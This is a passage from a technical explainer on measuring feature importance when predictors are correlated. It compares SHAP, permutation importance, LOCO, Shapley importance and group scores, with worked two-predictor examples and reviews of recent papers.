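g(u) = |u| × tanh(β|u|),

which is rounded near zero and almost equal to |u| elsewhere. With β = 10, a SHAP value of 0.5 stays at 0.5, but one of 0.05 becomes 0.023. The parameter β must grow with the sample, fast enough for the distortion to vanish but more slowly than the square root of the number of rows. Mean squared SHAP has no kink and needs no smoothing.

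Under the conditions of their theorem, the corrected estimate is approximately normal, so it has an ordinary 95 per cent interval. For a variable with no effect, the estimated variance goes to zero, so they recommend a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but makes it wider than necessary.

Whitehouse and colleagues' simulations test a companion method for learning the SHAP values of one variable, not the intervals. They use five variables, a non-linear outcome and between 500 and 20,000 rows. With the correction and the full data for both estimation steps, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 to 0.141 as the sample grew. Without the correction and with the data split in half, it fell from 1.745 to 0.288. These results don't separate the effect of the correction from that of splitting the data, but Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved accuracy.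 The simulations also did not involve serious collinearity, because the way the data were generated limits the correlation between any two variables to 0.6 and the VIF to 1.6.

### The theorem and correlated predictors

The weight α depends on a density ratio, which is how common a combination of values would be if two groups of variables were independent, divided by how common it really is. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that the average of this ratio raised to some power q greater than 2 is finite.

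For two standard normal predictors with positive correlation ρ, the condition is easy to check. The ratio is largest where x1 and x2 differ most, so let u = (x1 − x2)/√2. In the data, u has variance 1 − ρ. If the predictors were independent, it would have variance 1. Dividing the two normal densities gives a ratio that grows with u in proportion to

exp( ρu² / (2(1 − ρ)) ).

The density of u in the data is proportional to exp(−u²/(2(1 − ρ))). Raising the ratio to the power q and multiplying by this density gives

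exp( −(1 − qρ)u² / (2(1 − ρ)) ).

The average over all values of u is finite only if q|ρ| is below 1. This condition comes from the difference between x1 and x2 when ρ is positive and from their sum when ρ is negative. Since q must be greater than 2, the condition holds only for correlations below 0.5 in absolute value.

The same argument applies to any number of jointly normal variables if ρ is replaced by the correlation between one variable and the best linear combination of the others. That correlation must also be below 0.5, so every VIF must be below 1.33. In the intensive-care study, 11 of the 21 variables had a VIF above 2.

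Beyond this limit the theorem does not apply, but the interval may still be valid. In the simulations, for example, the correction improved the estimates even though the theorem about learning SHAP values assumes a bounded density ratio, an assumption that is false for normal predictors with any nonzero correlation.

Caution is still needed at a correlation of 0.95 because a few residuals could determine the correction. A row with x1 = 0.475 and x2 = −0.475 has a density ratio of about 23, compared with 0.3 for a row with both values at zero, and rows with such a large gap between x1 and x2 are rare. An analyst willing to assume a linear model avoids this problem, and the interval for x1 is again 0.04 to 0.76.

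### Tests of the ranking

Often the order of the variables matters more than the size of their scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, adapt tests that check whether the largest of several noisy estimates really belongs to the largest true value. One procedure works down from the top of the ranking, testing whether each variable's true score is larger than those of all the variables below it, and stops at the first comparison that isn't significant. The verified ranks are all correct with at least the chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Another procedure tests only whether the right K variables are at the top, in any order.

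The tests account for the analyst picking the winning variable after looking at the data. They compute each p-value from a normal distribution cut off at the point where that variable would no longer have won. With only two variables, this reduces to an ordinary two-sided test. Correcting separately for every pair would be much less powerful, because 21 variables have 210 pairs.

Goldwasser and Hooker also use the tests to decide when to stop an approximation. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false findings, so they either use a sequential test or calculate in advance how many more samples an unclear pair needs. On US census income data, repeated runs at the 90 per cent level should return the same set of top five variables at least 90 per cent of the time.

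These guarantees cover sampling error for a given model. The error comes from sampling coalitions and background rows for local SHAP values, and from sampling cases for mean absolute SHAP. In the two-predictor example, the scores of 0.40 and 0.24 have standard errors of 0.021 and 0.013 over 200 cases, and the test supports their order with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. It would support the reverse order just as strongly in most of the samples in which x2 comes first.

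Using standard errors from bootstrap refits in the same test would fix only part of the problem, because the test assumes that the scores are independent. Goldwasser and Hooker find that it is somewhat conservative for the mild correlations that sampling produces. But across refits, the scores of x1 and x2 have a correlation of about −0.95, like the coefficients behind them. The gap between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.36, whereas assuming independence gives 0.26. If the two predictors were equally important, a test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly rank one above the other about 16 per cent of the time. It is safer to compute the gap in each refit and use its spread.

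### Regression tables and tests for one trained model

Another way to attach p-values to a SHAP ranking is to run a regression afterwards. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) selects the top variables by mean absolute SHAP and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions, f(X), instead of the outcome y. The table lists the SHAP scores next to coefficients, robust standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values. It also reports how well the regression reproduces the predictions and how much the coefficients change across resamples of the cases.

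Unlike a ranking, the table puts each variable's SHAP score and coefficient in the same row. A variable with a U-shaped effect can have a large SHAP score and a coefficient of zero, and seeing both warns the reader not to look for a single direction. Kim and colleagues state that the coefficients summarise the trained model and that the p-values do not account for the selection by SHAP.

Readers used to regression tables would still probably take the intervals to be about y, not the model's predictions. If the trained model is itself a linear regression on x1 and x2, the second regression reproduces its predictions perfectly, so the residuals and standard errors are zero. Resampling the cases does not change this, because the model stays the same. The table would show no uncertainty about the coefficients of x1 and x2, even in the samples where their order is wrong.

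van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, bring the outcome back in. They compute SHAP values for patients who were not in the training data and test whether one variable's SHAP values help to predict what happened to those patients, given the SHAP values of the other variables. One version fits a regression with and without the variable's SHAP values and compares the likelihoods. The other groups patients whose remaining SHAP values are similar, shuffles the variable's SHAP values within each group, and checks whether the association with the outcome is stronger than in the shuffled data. It needs fewer assumptions but has less power.

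The tests were applied to a random forest that predicts relapse-free survival in colorectal cancer, trained on 676 patients and tested on 169. The p-values from the likelihood test were about 0.00002 for the genes as a group, 0.0000002 for disease stage, 0.05 for gender and 0.29 for age. When the SHAP calculation was changed so that genes also received credit for their effect through disease stage, the p-value for two summary variables derived from the genes fell from 0.10 to 0.007. The model and patients were the same, so a variable's significance depended on how SHAP divided the credit.

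Van de Wiel and colleagues say that the tests do not include the uncertainty of the trained model. Testing on new outcomes still improves on the standard error over cases, because a variable that the model relies on by mistake will usually fail the test. For collinear predictors, though, the result depends on the version of SHAP. With marginal SHAP and a linear model, the SHAP values of x1 are the centred x1 multiplied by a constant, and rescaling a predictor does not change its t-statistic. The likelihood test therefore gives practically the same p-values as an ordinary regression on the new patients. With 200 new patients, these are typically 0.03 for x1 and 0.19 for x2, the kind of p-values that lead analysts to use SHAP.

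Conditional SHAP, which van de Wiel and colleagues use, gives smaller p-values but changes their meaning. Suppose that only x1 affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 0.8, and that the fitted model matches this exactly. Conditional SHAP still assigns part of x1's contribution to x2. The SHAP values of x1 alone then predict the outcome less well than x1 itself does, and adding the SHAP values of x2 restores the lost accuracy. With 200 new patients, the typical p-value for x2 is about 0.003, although x2 has no effect on the outcome and the model does not use it.

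## Do other importance measures handle correlated predictors better?

No other importance measure can reliably rank x1 and x2 from 200 rows. Permutation importance depends on the estimated coefficients, as SHAP does. LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) measures how much the error rises when the model is refitted without a variable, and it is close to zero for both. Shapley-based measures of predictive value are almost equal for the two. Scoring the pair as one group gives a much more stable number but does not rank x1 against x2.

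### One function, three orders

The table includes the earlier predictor x3, which has a coefficient of 0.45 and is uncorrelated with x1 and x2. The scores are for a model with the true coefficients, and the noise variance is 1. All the scores except mean absolute SHAP are in units of squared error.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute marginal SHAP | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | x1, x3, x2 |
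| Permutation importance | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.41 | x1, x3, x2 |
| LOCO | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.203 | x3, x1, x2 |
| Shapley share of the reduction in error | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 | x1, x2, x3 |

The last row shows the quantity that Williamson and Feng estimate, expressed as squared error instead of R². The three orders come from the same function and population, so sampling error does not cause their disagreement.

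### LOCO and the t-statistic

For a linear model, two short formulas explain the middle rows:

- permutation importance of j = 2 × b(j)² × variance of x(j)
- LOCO of j = b(j)² × variance of x(j) / VIF of j

The first is the permutation formula from earlier, squared. LOCO is smaller because the refit model can use the other predictors to make up for the missing one. Refitting the regression without x1 raises the coefficient of x2 from 0.30 to 0.775, which recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. With a VIF of 10.3, the LOCO of x1 is therefore 0.024 instead of 0.25.

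Bladen and colleagues derive the LOCO result on a square-root scale, for predictors that are all equally correlated, and show that the square root of LOCO is proportional to the t-statistic:

t = √LOCO × √((n − 1) / noise variance)

In the two-predictor example, √0.024 × √199 gives 2.2 for x1, and the same calculation gives 1.3 for x2. These are the t-statistics from the regression output.

Their proof relies on a conjecture, which is correct, about how much of a dropped variable's coefficient the remaining variables absorb. By a standard result on omitted variables, each remaining variable's coefficient changes by the dropped variable's coefficient times the remaining variable's coefficient in a regression of the dropped variable on the others. For the correlations that Bladen and colleagues assume, this gives their formula. The link to t also holds outside their setting, because dropping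 a variable from any least-squares regression raises the sum of squared residuals by t² times the estimated noise variance. An analyst with the full regression output can therefore read the LOCO ranking on the training data from the t-statistics.

LOCO avoids one weakness of p-values. Its expected size hardly depends on the number of rows, so a trivial effect still gets a trivial score in a sample of a million. But like a p-value, it measures only what a variable adds to the rest. Removing x1 and x2 together raises the error by 0.625, but their separate LOCO scores add up to only 0.033. An uncorrelated predictor with a coefficient of 0.16 would outrank both.

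LOCO doesn't make the order of the pair more reliable either. The two coefficients have the same standard error, so the larger coefficient always has the larger t-statistic. LOCO on the training data puts x2 first in the same 33 per cent of samples as SHAP.

Bladen and colleagues checked the formulas in simulations with 3 to 12 predictors and 20 to 2,000 rows. Linear models matched the theory closely after a correction for small samples. Random forests followed the same trends less exactly, and their LOCO scores were below the theoretical value at weak correlations and above it at strong ones. Every predictor had the same coefficient, so the results show how collinearity changes the size of the scores but not how often it ranks predictors in the wrong order.

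### Shuffling creates impossible rows

Like marginal SHAP, permutation importance uses predictions for combinations of values that hardly ever occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows how this distorts importance scores for flexible models. In a model that includes sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy status creates rows for pregnant men, and the importance score depends on the predictions for those rows.

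Hooker and Mentch's main simulation has ten predictors, each uniform between 0 and 1. Predictors x1 to x5 each have a coefficient of 1, and the other five have coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only x1 and x2 are correlated. They trained a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network on 2,000 rows, and averaged the importance ranks over repeated simulations.

With no correlation, all three models ranked the predictors in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model kept this order, but the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, even though all five have the same coefficient, and often above the predictor with a coefficient of 1.2. More data only partly corrected this error. In a variant where x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, their correct average rank was 4, counting up from the least important. At strong correlations,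 their average rank fell as the sample grew, but never below 5.

A second experiment shows why. The outcome is x1 plus a little noise, and x2 has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Where there are data, the forest learns that only x1 matters. There are almost no data in the corners, where one predictor is high and the other low. Each tree extends a neighbouring region into each corner, and that region may reflect the value of x1 or of x2, depending on the tree's splits. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore depend on both predictors. Shuffling x2 moves many rows into these corners, which changes their predictions and makes x2 look important. The problem with neural networks is different, because their predictions vary much more between training runs in regions far from the data than in regions near it.

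Extrapolation alone doesn't explain why a forest overrates both predictors when both have real effects. Hooker and Mentch add that the two share a strong signal, so trees split on them more often. Bladen and colleagues similarly explain that if two nearly identical predictors each have a coefficient of 2, a split on either one captures a combined effect of about 4. If the coefficients have opposite signs, the effects partly cancel and the forest underrates both.

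### Restricted shuffling

Shuffling a variable only among realistic values avoids impossible rows, but it also removes the credit for information the variable shares with other predictors. Hooker and Mentch compare this method with refitting the model without the variable (LOCO), with a shuffled copy of it, and with a copy simulated from the other predictors. For a linear model, they prove that all four measures have the same expected value, apart from a factor of 2 and small errors. That value is proportional to the variable's squared coefficient, b², times the part of its variance that the other predictors don't explain.

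Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer a practical way to do the restricted shuffling:

1. Convert each variable to a normal scale by replacing its values with the matching quantiles of a normal distribution.
2. Predict the variable of interest from the others on that scale.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
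4. Convert the result to the original scale.

The new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the variables is normal after step 1. A second version replaces steps 2 and 3 with knockoffs, which are artificial variables with the same correlations as the originals.

They repeated the ten-predictor simulation with a correlation of 0.9. Ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of x1 and x2 in the forest but not in the neural network, unlike in Hooker and Mentch's results. The network's error on new data was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear function almost perfectly and probably extended it correctly into the empty corners. The forest's error was 0.12. How much a flexible model overrates correlated predictors therefore depends on both its type and how well it has learned the function.

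Restricted shuffling brought the scores close to what Borgonovo and colleagues call the ground truth, although the forest's scores remained variable. They define the ground truth as the importance that restricted shuffling would give each predictor in the true function, whereas Hooker and Mentch use the order of the coefficients. Under their definition, the importance of x1, which has a coefficient of 1, falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. That is below the 0.044 of the predictor with a coefficient of 0.5, so no method can match both standards here.

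Linear models are also vulnerable once they contain interactions. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with all pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance in test prices. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. Restricted shuffling reduced this to 0.72, but the knockoff version reduced it only to 54, so the two corrections can disagree widely.

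SHAP values from the same regression were no better. For a house with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448. Some of the artificial rows used to compute it had predictions near −1,000. SHAP values for access to highways, which is strongly correlated with the tax rate, reached about −400, so the two features' values probably cancelled out for many houses. An analyst can easily catch this error by checking whether any SHAP value exceeds the whole range of the outcome.

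### Four cases for LOCO and Shapley importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare LOCO with Shapley importance, a predictor's Shapley share of the reduction in population error. They use d predictors with variance 1 that are either independent or exact copies of each other. X1 has coefficient β and the others have coefficient γ.

| Coefficients | Predictors | LOCO of X1 | Shapley importance of X1 |
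|---|---|---|---|
| Only X1 has an effect | Independent | β² | β² |
| Only X1 has an effect | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| All except X1 have an effect | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| All except X1 have an effect | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

LOCO and Shapley values are both correct when predictors are independent, but Verdinelli and Wasserman consider both misleading when predictors are identical. If only X1 has an effect, its LOCO is zero and its Shapley value shrinks as copies are added. X1 can also have a large Shapley value when it has no effect.

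The 2023 preprint gives γ²d² for the last entry, which can't be right. The outcome's explained variance is γ²(d − 1)², and the Shapley formula divides it equally among d identical predictors. With ten predictors, each gets 8.1γ² of the total 81γ², but the preprint's formula would give each one 100γ². The correction doesn't affect the argument, because 8.1γ² is still far from zero.

The cases where X1 and X2 are identical are weaker evidence than they seem, however. No dataset can show which of the two has the effect, and any model can swap one for the other without changing a prediction. In the last case, we can call X1 unimportant only because we know the formula that generated the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman partly accept this, saying that the importance of a perfectly correlated variable cannot be estimated.

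A correlation of 0.95 gives a fairer test, because the two predictors can be distinguished with enough data. If x1 has a coefficient of 0.8 and x2 has none, the Shapley importance of x2 is 0.29 out of a total of 0.64, or 45 per cent, even though x2 has no effect of its own. The LOCO of x2 is correctly zero, but the LOCO of x1 is only 0.06.

### Correcting LOCO for correlation

An earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021), corrects LOCO to the value it would have if the variable were independent of the other predictors. The correction removes only the correlation between the variable and the others. It keeps the variable's distribution, the joint distribution of the others and the way the outcome depends on them all. In a linear model, the corrected LOCO is the squared coefficient times the variable's variance, which is 0.25 for x1 and 0.09 for x2 at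 any correlation below 1.

The corrected LOCO, like ordinary permutation importance, requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly occur. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that ordinary permutation importance is twice the corrected LOCO when the model predicts perfectly.

The correction also makes the estimate more biased, because errors in the estimated regression function enter it directly. In ordinary LOCO they enter squared, so small errors have little effect. Removing the added bias requires the same density ratio that causes problems for Whitehouse and colleagues' confidence intervals when predictors are strongly correlated.

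In one simulation, the second predictor is about three times the square of the first, so most combinations of the two never occur, and the corrected LOCO came out far too small. In four simulated examples with 10,000 rows each, the intervals for corrected LOCO from random forests contained the true value in 75, 0, 21 and 5 per cent of runs. Intervals from a version that allows the variable only a few polynomial terms and simple interactions, fitted with additive models, did so in 85 to 98 per cent. Analysts who want a correlation-free measure therefore have to make assumptions about the shape of the function.

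Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a Faustian bargain. They recommend the simpler change of dividing ordinary LOCO by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables don't explain. For x1 this gives 0.0244/0.0975 = 0.25, the squared coefficient, without any predictions for impossible rows. Some effect of correlation remains in non-linear models. *Feature Importance*, the journal version (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2024), keeps the recommendation.

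Random forests underestimated even this measure in a simulation with 21 correlated predictors, and the error grew with the correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman fixed this by fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals.

In the two-predictor example, dividing by the unexplained variance makes LOCO reflect the imprecision of the coefficient again. When the estimated coefficient of x1 varies by one standard error either way, from 0.27 to 0.73, its normalised LOCO varies from 0.07 to 0.53. The order of x1 and x2 still reverses in a third of samples. *AICO* (2025) proposes another measure, with confidence intervals, that is also proportional to the squared coefficient in a linear regression. Any such measure ranks two standardised predictors by the size of their coefficients, so their order is no more certain than it is in the regression.

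### The case for sharing credit

Williamson and Feng, by contrast, say that the Shapley measure will "clearly address the issue of correlated features". It gives two collinear predictors equal, positive importance, whereas earlier population measures would give almost none to either, even if each predicts the outcome well alone.

Williamson and Feng's intensive-care analysis includes the minimum, mean and maximum of each patient's Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Mean absolute SHAP gave these three summaries very different scores, which Williamson and Feng say should not happen with such highly correlated variables. Their own estimates were more alike. But the SHAP scores may have been correct for the models, since a model can rely on one summary and ignore the other two. The objection is valid only if the analyst wants to know about the coma scale itself rather than the model.

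Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that the Shapley formula averages over many small models that nobody would use. This objection is weak for collinear predictors, because leaving out x1 raises the error by only 2.4 per cent of the noise variance. Their complaint that a Shapley value is hard to interpret is stronger. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to measure x1. Adding x1 reduces the squared error by 0.616 if the hospital currently measures neither predictor, but by only 0.024 if it already measures x2. The Shapley importance, 0.32, is the average of the two and is wrong in both cases.

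Sharing credit makes more sense when the aim is to list everything related to the outcome. Williamson and Feng mention vaccine researchers looking for molecular measurements that predict whether a vaccine works. A measure that scored two good but correlated markers near zero would be useless to them, although sharing credit may also give credit to markers with no effect of their own.

Like conditional SHAP values, the shares depend on which variables are in the data. Adding an exact copy of x2 lowers the Shapley importance of x1 from 0.32 to 0.22 and of x2 from 0.30 to 0.20, which puts x2 slightly below x3.

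As Ning and colleagues point out, SAGE's definition takes correlation into account, so it would share credit between the predictors, giving them 0.32 and 0.30 in the example. The algorithm in the SAGE software ignores correlation and gives the 0.39 and 0.23 found earlier.

### Scoring correlated variables as a group

Adding the two SHAP values within each case and then taking the mean absolute value gives the pair a score of 0.63, compared with 0.40 for x1 alone. Across refits on new samples of 200 rows, the standard deviation is 0.06 for the pair's score and 0.18 for x1's.

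Ranking the pair together makes the comparison with x3 more reliable. The score of x3 is 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Ranked separately, x1 falls below x3 in about 42 per cent of samples, although x1's true score is higher. The pair falls below x3 in about 0.03 per cent of samples.

The group score has to come from the group itself, because the separate scores don't contain enough information.

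| Measure | x1 and x2 scored separately, then added | Scored together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Permutation importance | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| LOCO | 0.033 | 0.625 |

For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles both columns in the same order, so each value of x1 stays with its own x2. This avoids impossible pairs of x1 and x2 but can still create impossible combinations with other variables. For LOCO, the analyst refits the model without either column. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of variables together and then refit.

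Adding the Shapley importance values of a group's members can give a different total from treating the group as one player. With the copy of x2 in the data, x2 and its copy have a combined value of 0.40 if they enter separately and 0.30 if they enter as one group. This is a counterexample to Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), who list equality of the two totals as a property of Shapley values. Treating the group as one player is better here because its value then doesn't depend on how many copies the dataset contains.

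### What grouping gives up and who chooses the groups

A group score doesn't show which predictor in the group to treat, measure or remove. It can also hide large opposing effects. If the coefficients were 0.5 and −0.3, the group score would be only 0.19, although the separate scores would still be 0.40 and 0.24. The low score is accurate for most cases, where the two effects largely cancel. But a patient with an unusual difference between x1 and x2 would have a prediction far from the average, which the group score doesn't show.

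Adding a variable to a group never lowers the group's population LOCO, so larger groups have an advantage. Fixing the groups before seeing the scores prevents an analyst from adjusting them to move a favoured family up the ranking.

Williamson and Feng suggest grouping predictors in a scientifically meaningful way, such as putting all measurements from one medical device together. *Machine learning prediction and calibration of cellulose-based solid-phase extraction performance for pharmaceuticals*, a study of materials that extract drugs from water samples, describes shuffling related variables together where necessary, such as acidity with conductivity and solvent type with solvent volume.

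Verdinelli and Wasserman use the correlations in the data to form the groups. They start with one variable, add the variable most strongly correlated with it, recompute LOCO and continue until the group contains all the variables. A plot of LOCO against group size then shows how much of the first variable's importance its correlates had hidden. In their example, three predictors had pairwise correlations of 0.95, and the LOCO score became less distorted as the group grew.

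A correlation threshold can miss a group of related predictors. In the intensive-care study, a threshold of 0.7 would group the two kidney markers but leave sodium, chloride, bicarbonate and the anion gap separate. A clinician who knows how laboratories calculate the anion gap would group those four, and their high VIFs would also indicate collinearity.

The choice among the measures depends on the question:

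| Question | Suitable measure | Behaviour under collinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables move this model's predictions? | Mean absolute marginal SHAP | Describes the fitted model, but refits can reverse the order; flexible models may use impossible rows |
| Can a hospital stop collecting this variable? | LOCO | Near zero for each of two close substitutes, even if losing both would be costly |
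| Which variables are related to the outcome, directly or through others? | Population Shapley importance | Nearly equal for close correlates, including useless ones; changes when copies are added |
| Which variable has the larger effect with the others held fixed? | Coefficient with its interval, or normalised LOCO in flexible models | The target stays the same in a linear model, but the interval widens with the VIF |
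| How much does a family of related measurements matter? | Group SHAP for the model, group LOCO for the outcome | Stable for the family, with no information about its members |
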